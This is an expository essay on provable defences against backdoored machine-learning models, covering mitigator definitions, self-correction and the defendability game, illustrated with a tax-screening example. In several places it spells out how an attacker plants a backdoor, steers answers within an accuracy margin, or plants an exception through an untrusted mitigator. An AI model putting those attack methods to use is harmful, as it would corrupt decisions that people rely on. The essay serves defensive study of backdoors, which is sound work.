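Eve may still have influence inside the margin. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that, with their basic mitigator for linear functions, she can fully control where in the interval the answer falls. How much this matters depends on what the office does with the answer. Suppose the margin is $100 and the office audits everyone whose estimated underpayment exceeds $1,000. Eve can't prevent the audit of a filing whose canonical answer is $5,000, but if the canonical answer is $1,050, she may be able to bring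 the answer down to $960 and avoid the audit.

She can also do damage by making many small changes in the same direction. If the office adds up 10,000 estimates to forecast its revenue, and each is $90 too low, the total is $900,000 too low. An optional third condition addresses this. The mitigator is unbiased if its average answer equals the canonical one for every input:

E[y*] = g_ideal(x*)

The errors in the sum then tend to cancel. If they are independent and each is below $100, the total will typically be off by at most about $10,000.

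Unbiasedness doesn't solve the audit problem, because Eve may still influence how widely the answers spread within the margin. If the answers for the $1,050 filing are $960 and $1,140 equally often, their average is correct, but the filer escapes an audit half the time. A defender who sums predictions needs unbiasedness, but one who compares them with a threshold needs a different condition.

### Randomised rounding

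Rounding the answers coarsely, with a random offset, limits Eve's influence inside the margin. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it turns any cutoff-secure mitigator into one that satisfies a weak form of total variation security, at some cost in accuracy. The relevant measure compares two randomised functions input by input:

LocalTV(f, f′) = the largest value of TV(f(x), f′(x)) over all inputs x

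The defender picks a number β > 0 and sets a rounding unit α = β·δ₁. The new mitigator works as follows:

1. Run the original mitigator to get an answer y.
2. Draw an offset b at random between 0 and α.
3. Output y + b, rounded down to a multiple of α.

The new canonical function applies the same random rounding to the old one. Suppose we round y and the old canonical answer with the same offset b. Except with negligible probability, the two values are less than δ₁ apart before rounding. They round to different multiples only if b places a multiple of α between them. The offsets that do this fill an interval no longer than δ₁, so this happens with probability at most δ₁/α = 1/β. Hence the LocalTV distance from the new canonical function is at most μ(s) + 1/β, while the margin of accuracy grows from δ₁ to δ₁(1 + β).

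In the audit example with β = 20, the rounding unit is $2,000. An answer of $960 becomes $2,000 with probability 48%, and an answer of $1,050 becomes $2,000 with probability 52.5%. Otherwise, each becomes $0. If the office audits everyone whose rounded estimate is $2,000 or more, Eve's change from $1,050 to $960 lowers the chance of an audit by 4.5 percentage points. Without rounding, the same change would have determined whether there was an audit. Rounding also preserves the average, since 48% of $2,000 is $960.

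This protection greatly loosens the margin of accuracy, from $100 to $2,100. Limiting Eve's influence to one percentage point would require β = 100 and a margin of $10,100. Eve's remaining influence is also not negligible, because 1/β does not shrink as s grows. If she has 1,000 clients near the threshold, a 4.5-point change for each prevents about 45 audits. LocalTV also covers only one answer at a time, and its guarantee weakens as answers accumulate, whereas total variation security for a global mitigator covers all answers together. This is why the paper calls the result weak.

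### A simulator that never sees the model

In their April 2026 MIT lecture, Vafa and colleagues express the same idea in terms of a simulator. Cryptographers often use simulators to show that something has no influence or reveals no information. For example, an eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message if someone who had never seen the original could have produced an equally convincing ciphertext.

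For backdoors, the simulator is a procedure Sim that can draw clean samples from D but has no access to the suspect model. A mitigation algorithm A is secure for D only if some simulator exists such that, for every accurate model M and every input x, A^(M,D)(x) is close to Sim^D(x) in total variation distance. A must also meet the lecture's requirements of accuracy and a large saving over relearning. The simulator replaces the canonical distribution and, like it, is fixed before the model. If a procedure that never saw Eve's model could have given practically the same answer, her choice of model had practically no effect on that answer. According to the lecture slides, one could equally require the simulator to be accurate, since its answers are nearly the same as the mitigator's.

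This version also requires the mitigator to be more efficient than relearning, so the simulator must use more resources than the mitigator. The simulator produces accurate answers from clean samples alone, which makes it a form of relearning. If it needed no more resources than the mitigator, the defender could run it and discard Eve's model, and the mitigator would no longer be more efficient than relearning. The simulator exists only for the proof, so nobody has to run it.

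The lecture's definition is not quite interchangeable with the STOC paper's, because it requires statistical closeness for each input, which cutoff security doesn't provide. A mitigator whose numerical answers are always within $100 of the canonical ones can still be at total variation distance 1 from them. Rounding reduces the distance only to about 1/β. For numerical labels, the STOC paper's more detailed definitions therefore describe the guarantee more exactly.

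### Why a user should trust the output

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a short argument for trusting a model that a mitigator derived from Eve's. Suppose the user would be happy to use a model drawn from the canonical distribution. Suppose also that the dissimilarity function captures everything the user cares about, so that the user would trust any distribution with negligible dissimilarity from a trusted one. Then the user should trust the mitigator's output.

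They compare this with the argument for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Its supporters say that a person need not worry about contributing data, because the published result will be essentially the same with or without that person's record. The measure of dissimilarity there is

λ(P, Q) = the largest value of ln(P(A)/Q(A)) over all events A

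If this is at most 1, no event can become more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An event that had a 10% chance without the person's data has at most about a 27% chance with it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rank this standard above cutoff security but below their own total variation guarantee, which allows almost no change.

The ranking relies on the total variation distance being negligible. A fixed distance of 0.001 would let an impossible event become one with a probability of one in a thousand, which the privacy measure rules out because it limits the ratio between probabilities. Eve also has more influence than a participant in a study, since she supplies the entire model rather than one record among many. Her choice can still make so little difference because the structure of the task restricts what an accurate model can look like.

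Differential privacy guarantees that one person's participation hardly affects a study's conclusions, but those conclusions may still be bad for the people in the study. Similarly, secure mitigation guarantees that Eve's choice hardly affects the output, but whether the output is any good depends on the canonical distribution.

### If the canonical distribution is poor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give two examples of a benign canonical distribution. One is the output of an honest training algorithm, which is what the user would have got by training the model at home. The other is a uniform draw from all models with loss at most ε₁, for some reasonable meaning of "uniform". They argue, correctly, that neither singles out any input maliciously, but the two distributions give very different protection against someone who chooses the input.

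In the uniform draw, with 20 yes-or-no answers and a loss of at most 0.1%, all filings are equally likely to be mislabeled, so each has at most a 0.1% chance of getting the wrong label. A tax evader who picks a filing in advance gains almost nothing. Honest training usually spreads its errors much less evenly. For example, 1% of filers might claim an unusual farming deduction, and the training sample might contain so few fraudulent claims that honestly trained models pass every filing with that deduction. This lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. A secure mitigator with this canonical distribution will reproduce the weakness. Eve didn't create it, but she can find it by training her own model on similar data, and then advise her clients to claim the deduction. The definition prevents her from adding weaknesses, but anyone can still exploit those that honest training would have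 left.

A more serious problem arises if the mitigator itself comes from someone untrustworthy. The formal condition requires only that a suitable G_ideal exists, not that it is benign. Suppose Eve also sells the office a mitigator whose models are excellent except that they pass every filing from one particular address. Both conditions hold, because the output doesn't depend on the suspect model and the exception hardly affects accuracy, but the canonical distribution contains Eve's exception. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues exclude this case by saying that the defender defines the canonical distribution, but they say this in their explanation of the definition, not in its mathematics. A buyer who hears that a mitigator is provably secure should therefore ask which canonical distribution the proof uses.

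### If the dissimilarity function misses something

In the earlier audit example, a difference of $90 is negligible under the cutoff measure but decides whether the office audits someone. The defender can respond by choosing a smaller cutoff, if some mitigator achieves it, or by adding random rounding. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues stress that the defender chooses λ according to which aspects of the predicted labels matter. The defender therefore has to decide how the office will use the predictions before choosing a mitigator, and a later change of use can invalidate the choice. For example, an office that first adds up estimates and later uses them to select people for audit needs to reconsider λ.

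Total variation security for a global mitigator leaves no such gap for anything that depends on the repaired model's answers. However, it compares only functions, so it does not cover how a program computes its answers. Two programs can compute the same function while one takes a thousand times as long or contains fragments of somebody's private data. A defender who cares about such differences has to check the mitigator's output for them separately.

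### What the defender can check and what it has to assume

Both guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate, with a loss of at most ε₀, and the population distribution to belong to the family for which the mitigator works. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat only the condition on the population as a security assumption, because the defender can test the model's accuracy directly.

For ε₀ = 0.01, the accuracy test described earlier needs on the order of 1/ε₀² = 10,000 clean samples, depending on the confidence the defender wants. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. If the model fails the test, the office rejects it and does not attempt mitigation.

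The office has to draw its test samples after it receives the model, or at least keep them secret from Eve. If she knows which filings the office will test, she can build a model that labels those correctly and mislabels as many others as she likes.

The clean samples used in the accuracy check also count towards the total that mitigation needs, even though some of the local mitigators use none themselves. If labels follow a linear rule exactly, 1,001 typical clean samples determine a linear function of 1,000 features, so a check that uses 10,000 samples would need more data than relearning the function. With a million features, relearning needs about a million samples, while the check still needs about 10,000. The office also has to run the check only once for each model, however many filings it then processes.

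The condition on the population is harder to verify. Each mitigator works for a particular family of distributions, such as those whose correct labels are close to a linear function of the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't know of a general property that is both necessary and sufficient for secure mitigation, so they define specific families and prove a theorem for each. They assume that the distribution comes from nature, that Eve can't influence it, and that the defender knows enough about the task to say which family the distribution belongs to. If the defender chooses the wrong family, the guarantee no longer applies.

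In some cases the defender may also be able to test this condition. A 2018 method by Kong and Valiant does so for distributions close to a linear function, under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also raise the possibility of proving, for certain global mitigators, that an accurate repaired model implies a suitable population. The defender could then verify the condition by checking the repaired model's accuracy. Without such a proof, good accuracy after mitigation is no more evidence of security than good accuracy before it.

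The assumption that nature chooses the distribution can also fail over time. Once taxpayers know that a model screens their filings, some will change how they file, so the office's sample from last year may no longer represent the current population. The office can repeat the accuracy check on new samples, but it must again rely on judgement to decide whether the new population still belongs to the right family.

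## Mitigators proved to meet the clean-model definition

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that secure mitigators exist for three families of tasks. In the first, the correct labels are close to a function whose Fourier coefficients are all either zero or large, a condition that many simple yes-or-no rules satisfy. In the other two, they are close to a linear function or to a polynomial. The mitigators all build on self-correction, a method from around 1990 for getting reliable answers from an unreliable program. Such a program is right on most inputs but may be wrong on the one the user needs, so the user is in nearly the same position as the tax office.

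### Self-correction

The method comes from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994), first presented at a conference in 1990. To illustrate it, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, so that results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

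P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

The u cancels, so the result is x + y whenever all three calls are right, which happens more than half the time. The user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result, without having to find out which of P's answers are wrong. The chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions.

This example depends on the errors being random. An attacker could make P fail on every sum that starts with a particular x. Only one sum in n starts with x, but the call P(x, +, u) would fail for every u. Withstanding an attacker who chooses where the errors are requires each query, taken on its own, to be uniformly random over all possible inputs.

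*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a program that meets this condition by computing remainders. Suppose the user wants the remainder of 100 after division by 7, and P accepts numbers from 0 to 7,167. The user picks a random number in that range, say 4,321, subtracts it from 100, and adds 7,168 because the result is negative, which gives 2,947. The user then queries P on both numbers. If P is correct on both, it returns 2 and 0, which add up to 2, the remainder of 100. Each query is uniformly random, although the two together determine the number 100. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, an attempt fails at most 10% of the time, so a majority vote over repeated attempts is reliable. This holds even if an attacker chose the 5% and included 100.

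This works because of random self-reducibility. A function f has this property if anyone can easily compute f(x) from x, some random inputs a₁, …, a_c, and the values f(a₁), …, f(a_c). The inputs may depend on each other and on x, but each must be random on its own. If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, all c values are right with probability at least 1 − cε, so a majority vote works whenever cε is below one half.

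Warmbrand also requires a self-corrector to be "different", meaning that it does not simply compute f by itself. Similarly, a mitigator must use fewer resources than relearning. However, a self-corrector's user knows exactly which function the program should compute, while the tax office knows at most what kind of function the correct labels follow.

### Decoding a polynomial along a line

Knowing what kind of function gives the correct labels can be enough to mitigate a backdoor. Vafa and colleagues explain a method for polynomials that they trace to *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991). The inputs are lists of n numbers modulo a prime, and a polynomial f of degree at most d gives the correct label for each input. The user knows d but not the coefficients of f, and has a model M that is wrong on at most a fraction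 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

To find f(x\*), the user picks a random direction b and queries M at d + 1 points on the line through x\*:

x\* + b, x\* + 2b, …, x\* + (d + 1)b

Each point is uniformly random on its own, so all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Along the line, f is a polynomial in one variable, the number of steps from x\*. Its degree is still at most d, so d + 1 values determine it, and its value at step zero is f(x\*).

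For d = 2, the formula for that value is 3 times the first answer, minus 3 times the second, plus the third. Suppose arithmetic is modulo 101, the unknown polynomial multiplies its two inputs, and x\* = (3, 4), so the right answer is 12. With b = (10, 20), the queries are (13, 24), (23, 44) and (33, 64), and the correct products modulo 101 are 9, 2 and 92. The formula gives 27 − 6 + 92 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101, so the user recovers the right answer at (3, 4) without querying M there.

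The tax office therefore doesn't have to pass an attacker's filing to the suspect model. The filing determines only which line the queries lie on, and each query is still a random input.

### A precedent from cryptography

Self-correction needs structure that links a function's value at one input to its values elsewhere. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles*, a paper from the CRYPTO 2018 conference, deals with functions that have no such structure. Cryptographers often analyse a hash function as a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query. An attacker might supply an implementation that is wrong on a negligible fraction of inputs, which could be enough to log in without a password. Because a random oracle's values are unrelated, nobody can recover the correct value at a corrupted input from the values at other inputs.

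Russell, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles*, the full version of the paper, combine many subverted functions h₀, …, h_ℓ into a new one:

h_R(x) = h₀(h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ … ⊕ h_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ))

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The user draws the random, public strings r₁, …, r_ℓ after the attacker has supplied the functions. Russell and colleagues prove that the resulting function is as good as a random oracle, even against someone who knows these strings. As in the clean-model definition, the aim is a function as good as an honest draw, and it need not agree with the original function. *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited* (2021) showed that the first proof had gaps and gave a new proof for the same construction. The 2024 version also fills the gaps.

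### A global mitigator for Fourier-heavy functions

The global mitigator of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues takes inputs made up of n yes-or-no answers, coded as +1 and −1, with all combinations equally likely. For any set S of the answers, let χ_S(x) be their product. Every function on these inputs is a weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x), summed over all sets S, where f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)]

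The weights f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f. If f also takes only the values +1 and −1, a coefficient measures how well the product predicts f. A coefficient of 0.5 means the two agree on 75% of inputs, and zero means they agree on exactly half.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. The squared coefficients of a yes-or-no function add up to 1, so a τ-heavy one has at most 1/τ² non-zero coefficients. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the answers are τ-heavy for a fairly large τ.

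The mitigator has two steps:

1. Query the suspect model to find out which of its coefficients are large.
2. Estimate those coefficients again from clean samples, by averaging y·χ_S(x), and output the weighted sum with the new weights.

For yes-or-no labels, the final model outputs the sign of that sum. The mitigator thus takes only a list of sets from the suspect model and computes all the numbers from the clean samples.

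With n answers there are 2ⁿ sets, too many to check one by one, so the first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm (1989), which groups the sets by which of the first few answers they contain. The algorithm estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group by querying the model on pairs of inputs that agree on all the later answers. It drops groups whose sum is too small and splits the others by the next answer. Few groups remain after each round because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so the number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and the security parameter.

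### A worked example with majority

Suppose a filing has 20 answers, and the correct label is the majority of the first three. In Fourier form, this rule is

maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

All four non-zero coefficients have size 1/2, so τ = 1/2. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows the suspect model an error of up to (τ/12)², which is 1/576 here. Eve may therefore mislabel any 1,820 of the 1,048,576 possible filings.

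Changing the label of one input x changes f(x)·χ_S(x) by 2, so mislabeling 1 input in 576 can shift a coefficient by at most 2/576, about 0.0035. In any model Eve is allowed to supply, the four large coefficients have sizes between 0.4965 and 0.5035, and all the others have size at most 0.0035. Except with negligible probability, the algorithm lists every set whose coefficient has size at least 2τ/3 (about 0.33) and none whose coefficient has size below τ/2 (0.25), so it returns the same four sets for every permitted model.

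The mitigator then estimates the four coefficients from clean samples. If each estimate is off by less than 0.25, the weighted sum has the right sign on all 1,048,576 filings, so the final model labels them all correctly, including those that Eve had mislabeled. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 clean samples make the estimates this accurate with a probability of about 99.997%.

The mitigator doesn't keep the suspect model's own coefficients, although they would be accurate enough, because Eve could choose them within a margin of 0.0035 and the output would still depend on her choice. With new estimates, the output depends only on the clean samples and the list. The list is the same for every permitted model except with negligible probability, so the total variation distance between the output's distribution and the canonical distribution is negligible, as the definition requires.

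### The accuracy the Fourier mitigator needs

The theorem requires a very accurate suspect model. The permitted error, (τ/12)², is at most 1/144, or about 0.7%, because no coefficient of a yes-or-no function exceeds 1 in size. The guarantee therefore can't cover Eve's original model, which was wrong on 10% of filings. If the correct label depends on seven of 128 answers, some coefficients may be as small as 1/64, and the permitted error drops to about one filing in 590,000. The correct labels must also be within (τ/12)² of a τ-heavy function, so a task with 1% unavoidable noise is excluded too.

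In the majority example, the limit is stricter than necessary. Even if Eve mislabeled 8% of filings, no coefficient would shift by more than 0.16, and the list would stay the same. The theorem's limit comes from an argument that also covers numerical functions, where removing a coefficient of size τ adds a squared error of only τ². If the theorem allowed that much error, Eve could choose which coefficient to remove, and different choices would give different lists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that going beyond τ² would probably need new ideas.

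The number of clean samples needed also grows quickly as τ shrinks. If the target error shrinks in proportion to τ², halving τ multiplies that number by about 16. Finding the list, the step that can make relearning slow, takes no clean samples.

### Why adding random numbers fails for real-valued inputs

The other mitigators are local, so they return one label for a given input x\*. They cover inputs with n numerical features that are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex set (a region without dents or holes, such as a ball). The defender must know this region. Real tax filings would not be spread uniformly over such a region, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list finding broader families that are common in real data as a main direction for future work.

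Suppose the correct label is a linear function of the features. The mitigator can't reliably use the method from the remainder program, which adds the model's answers at a random input u and at x\* − u. Real numbers don't wrap around, so x\* − u may not be a possible input. If the region of possible inputs is a ball of radius 1 with 100 features, and x\* is 0.9 from the centre, x\* − u falls inside the ball only about twice in a million attempts. Even when it does, its distribution isn't uniform, because it depends on x\*, which Eve may have chosen.

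Querying the model at evenly spaced points on a line through x\* doesn't work either. Take a 20-dimensional ball centred at x\*. The points within half a radius of the centre make up 1/2²⁰ of the ball's volume, or about one millionth, so Eve can corrupt the model on all of them with almost no loss of accuracy. But if the mitigator picks points evenly along a radius, half of its queries fall in this region.

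### Correlated sampling

The correlated sampling lemma solves this problem by choosing distances along the line differently:

1. Pick a point x uniformly at random from the region.
2. Draw the line from x\* through x to the edge of the region, and let t be its length.
3. Pick a new distance r′ between 0 and t with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ.
4. Let x′ be the point on the line at distance r′ from x\*.

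The density gives more weight to large distances because most of a high-dimensional region's volume is far from any given point. The points x and x′ are each uniformly distributed over the whole region, and they lie on a line with x\*. For the ball with 20 features, each point has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the corrupted centre.

Along the line, a linear function changes at a constant rate, so two values determine it. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x\*, the mitigator's estimate of the label at x\* is

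g = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′)

Suppose the correct labels are $870 at distance 0.9 and $890 at distance 0.8. The estimate is (0.9 × 890 − 0.8 × 870)/0.1 = $1,050. If the model gives $871 and $889, the estimate is $1,033. Errors of $1 in the labels cause an error of $17 in the estimate, because the two points are much closer to each other than to x\*.

When there are many features, nearly all points are far from x\*, and the two distances are typically almost equal. The magnification then grows in proportion to n. The mitigator discards pairs whose distances are too similar and keeps at least one pair in eight on average.

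Some of the remaining pairs may still include a badly mislabeled point, which can make the resulting estimate arbitrarily wrong. The mitigator therefore outputs the median of its estimates rather than the average, because the median stays within the range of the good estimates as long as most of them are good. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the suspect model and the best linear rule each differ from the label by more than a small tolerance on at most 1% of inputs. Under this assumption, the chance that a remaining pair includes a bad label is at most 32%, so the median is reliable with enough pairs.

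### What the linear mitigator costs

To guarantee a final margin of δ, the linear mitigator needs a suspect model that is within δ/20n of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs. It uses 640s queries, where s is the security parameter, and fails with probability at most 4e^(−s). With s = 20, it uses 12,800 queries and fails with probability less than one in 100 million. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, and the mitigator needs clean samples only for the separate accuracy check.

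The accuracy requirement is strict. For a final margin of $100 with 1,000 features, the suspect model must be accurate to within half a cent on 99% of filings. The correct labels must also follow a linear rule just as closely, which is unlikely because unpaid tax is so irregular. The guarantee is cutoff security, with the linear rule as the canonical function.

### The attacker's influence inside the margin

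The median removes wild errors but not small errors that all push the answer in the same direction. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and Eve cares about a filing at the centre of the ball. About 99.3% of filings lie between 0.995 and 1 from the centre. Eve adds a small error to each label. The error rises steadily from minus half a cent at distance 0.995 to plus half a cent at distance 1, so her model stays within the tolerance on more than 99% of filings. But an error that rises by one cent over a distance of 0.005 rises by $2 over a distance of 1, so extending the line back to the centre gives an answer about $2 too low. Every pair gives the same wrong answer, so taking the median makes no difference.

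This simple attack gives Eve much less than the full control over the margin that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues attribute to the attacker, but it multiplies the half-cent error by about 400 and lets her choose the error's direction.

Their improved mitigator removes this kind of systematic error by using clean samples. It requires that any noise in the correct labels is small, independent of the input and symmetric around zero. It works as follows:

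1. Take a clean sample and find a second point on the line by correlated sampling. Estimate the label at x\* from the sample's true label and the model's label at the second point.
2. Take a different clean sample and compare the model's label with the true one. Magnify the difference by the factor that extending a line to x\* would apply.
3. Subtract the result of step 2 from the estimate in step 1.

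Eve's errors affect the first estimate only through the model's label. The amount subtracted from that estimate has the same probability distribution as her effect on it, whatever she did to the model. The difference between two independent quantities with the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so the corrected estimates are spread symmetrically around the canonical answer.

The two steps have to use different samples because the argument is valid only if the samples are independent. Suppose two dependent quantities take the values (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) with equal probability. Both have the same distribution, but their difference is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, which is not symmetric.

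### The mean of medians

The mitigator still has to combine the corrected estimates into one answer. Outliers can distort a plain average. The standard remedy is the median of means, which averages small batches and takes the median of those averages, but it fails if outliers are common. If a third of the values are outliers, a batch of two has a 5/9 chance of containing at least one, so most of the averages may be useless. A single median over all the estimates can also be inaccurate. If half the good values are $50 too low and half are $50 too high, the median will usually be off by $50.

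Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore use the mean of medians. They divide m values into about √m batches of about √m values each (100 batches of 100 for 10,000 values), take the median of each batch, and average the medians. The medians remove the outliers, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Because the estimates are symmetric around the canonical answer, the result is unbiased, although Eve can still affect its spread.

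The improved mitigator also magnifies errors less when n is large. It turns a tolerance of δ/n into a final margin of δ/n^(1/10), so the error grows by a factor of n^(9/10), whereas the basic mitigator's factor is proportional to n. The improved mitigator needs about √n·ln n clean samples, or 13,800 for a million features.

The improvement holds only for "large enough" n, and the constants in the proof make that condition very hard to meet. For a million features, the theorem's detailed formula gives a margin of 0.88δ, while the simpler expression gives 0.25δ. The proof's bound on the probability of exceeding the margin stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. The procedure may work much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this for any realistic dataset. The absence of bias follows from symmetry and doesn't depend on these constants.

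### Polynomials

The mitigator for polynomials of degree d extends the basic linear one. It uses correlated sampling to find d + 1 points on a line through x\*, fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's outputs at those points, and evaluates it at x\*. It repeats this s times and takes the median. The suspect model and the best polynomial can each miss the label by more than the tolerance on at most a 1/(20d) fraction of inputs (2.5% for d = 2). Each estimate is then good with probability at least 19/30 (about 63%), which is enough for the median to work. The mitigator uses s(d + 1) queries and, like the basic linear one, no clean samples.

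Real-valued labels can be slightly off, whereas an answer in arithmetic modulo a prime is either right or wrong. Fitting a curve magnifies these small errors more than fitting a straight line does. With points at distances 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 from x\*, errors of $1 in the three labels can change a quadratic estimate by $127, compared with $17 for a linear estimate from the points at 0.8 and 0.9.

In the proof, the error grows by a factor of

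4(80nd²)^d

For n = 10 and d = 2, this is about 41 million. The formal statement of the theorem misprints the relation between the two margins, multiplying by (80nd²)^d where the algorithm and the proof divide by it. To guarantee a final margin of $100, the suspect model must be this accurate on nearly all inputs:

| Number of features | Linear rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.50 | $0.0000024 |
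| 100 | $0.05 | $0.000000024 |
| 1,000 | $0.005 | $0.00000000024 |

Better constants could improve these figures, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that growth of order n to a power proportional to d is unavoidable if the mitigator must recover the true polynomial. A quadratic rule with ten features has only 66 coefficients, so if the labels followed such a rule to within a few millionths of a dollar, the tax office could relearn it from a modest number of clean samples.

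## Security as recognising the trigger at run time

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved their mitigators secure only for tasks whose labels follow particular mathematical patterns. Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier job, and their theorem covers every class of yes-or-no functions. Their defender examines one input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger, without repairing the model or supplying a better label.

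"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" has the defender check inputs for the trigger at run time, because a defender who has to judge the model as a whole faces undetectable backdoors. The paper argues that checking inputs at run time is enough if the attacker has only one chance to modify the model, since the check acts like a further modification that the defender makes afterwards. The attacker is also weaker in that it doesn't choose the trigger, which is picked at random.

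### The defendability game

The definition is a game about a class F of functions that label n-bit inputs with 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The attacker knows the defender's procedure. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
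4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a new random input from D, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function has to differ from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else. It is ε-valid if

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

The defender wins by accepting the original function with its ordinary input or rejecting the backdoored function with its trigger. If f\* is not ε-valid, the defender wins that case automatically. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single procedure wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

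In the tax office example, f could be a screening model that Eve has already built. A randomly chosen taxpayer then pays her to change the decision on his filing. She may alter the model's decisions on a fraction ε of filings, including his. The office has the model's full description and random filings, but no clean samples.

Tossing a coin wins half the time, so only confidence above 50% is useful. The confidence also averages two kinds of error, missed triggers and false alarms. A procedure that never missed a trigger could have 99% confidence and still wrongly reject 2% of ordinary filings, or 20,000 in a million.

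Because labels are yes or no, an office that correctly rejects a filing as a trigger also learns the original function's label for it, which is the opposite of the backdoored function's. That label may still be wrong, because the attacker also chose the original function and the game never refers to a correct label.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If the attacker could pick the trigger, they could draw one at random and then choose both functions to suit it. Christiano and colleagues show with a simple example that no defender could defeat this strategy.

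For each input a, the indicator function 1ₐ gives 1 on a and 0 on every other input. Suppose F consists of these functions, 1 means "audit", and all filings are equally likely. Each model in F then audits exactly one filing.

If the attacker sees x\* before choosing either model, it can choose an original that audits only x\* and a backdoored model that audits only some other random filing b. The two models disagree only on x\* and b. If each filing has 20 yes-or-no answers, those are about two in a million of the possible filings.

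Whether the defender receives the original or the backdoored model, that model audits one random filing, and the input is a separate random filing. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have identical distributions, so even a defender with unlimited computing power wins only half the time. The attacker has in effect removed a peculiarity from the original function instead of adding one.

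In the actual game, the attacker must choose an original function 1ₐ before the trigger x\* is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so the original gives 0 on it and the backdoored function must give 1. The only function in the class that does this is the one that audits only x\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model gives 1 on the current input. With 20 answers and equally likely filings, this rule fails about once in a million games.

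### VC dimension and the statistical theorem

How well a defender can do depends on how varied the functions in the class are. The standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that gives those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

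The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single input either label but none of them gives 1 on two inputs. The class of all functions on 20 yes-or-no answers has VC dimension 1,048,576, because it shatters the entire set of inputs. If R bits are enough to describe any function in a class, the class has at most 2ᴿ functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. According to the Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

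For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Writing d for the VC dimension, their proof shows that some defender achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can hold any defender to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or to ½ where these formulas give less. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best confidence therefore lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in a thousand, no defender can exceed 50.05%.

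Learning a function from the class takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to d. The original and backdoored functions differ on about one in every 1/ε examples. If 1/ε is much larger than d, a defender can learn the original function before seeing an example where the two differ.

### Learning from the suspect function and voting

The defender in the proof uses this gap. Given a function f′ and an input x′, the defender tries to predict what the original function would give on x′:

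1. Draw m − 1 random inputs, label them with f′, and predict the label of x′ from these examples alone.
2. Repeat this with new examples, r times in all.
3. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

The proof makes its predictions with a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, which errs on a random input with probability at most d/m. If the defender has the original function, most predictions will usually match its answer. If the defender has the backdoored function, a batch of examples that contains no input on which the two functions differ is also a batch of examples of the original. The prediction on the trigger then usually matches the original's label, which differs from the backdoored function's label.

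Larger batches give more accurate predictions but are more likely to include an example where the two functions differ. The proof sets the batch size m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps that probability at or below 1/5. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000,000, a batch has 200,000 examples and the prediction error is at most 0.5%.

Voting removes only some of the errors. The batches are independent, so with many of them, the share that includes a difference almost certainly stays below a quarter. But some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch, and repetition does not help with those. In this example, the proof allows up to 1% false alarms and up to 2% missed triggers, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. With r = 2,000, that term is below 0.005%, but the defender has to evaluate the model about 400 million times to judge a single filing.

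The prediction method's guarantee holds only on average over random inputs, so the proof needs a random trigger. If Eve could choose her client, she could look for a filing that the method gets wrong.

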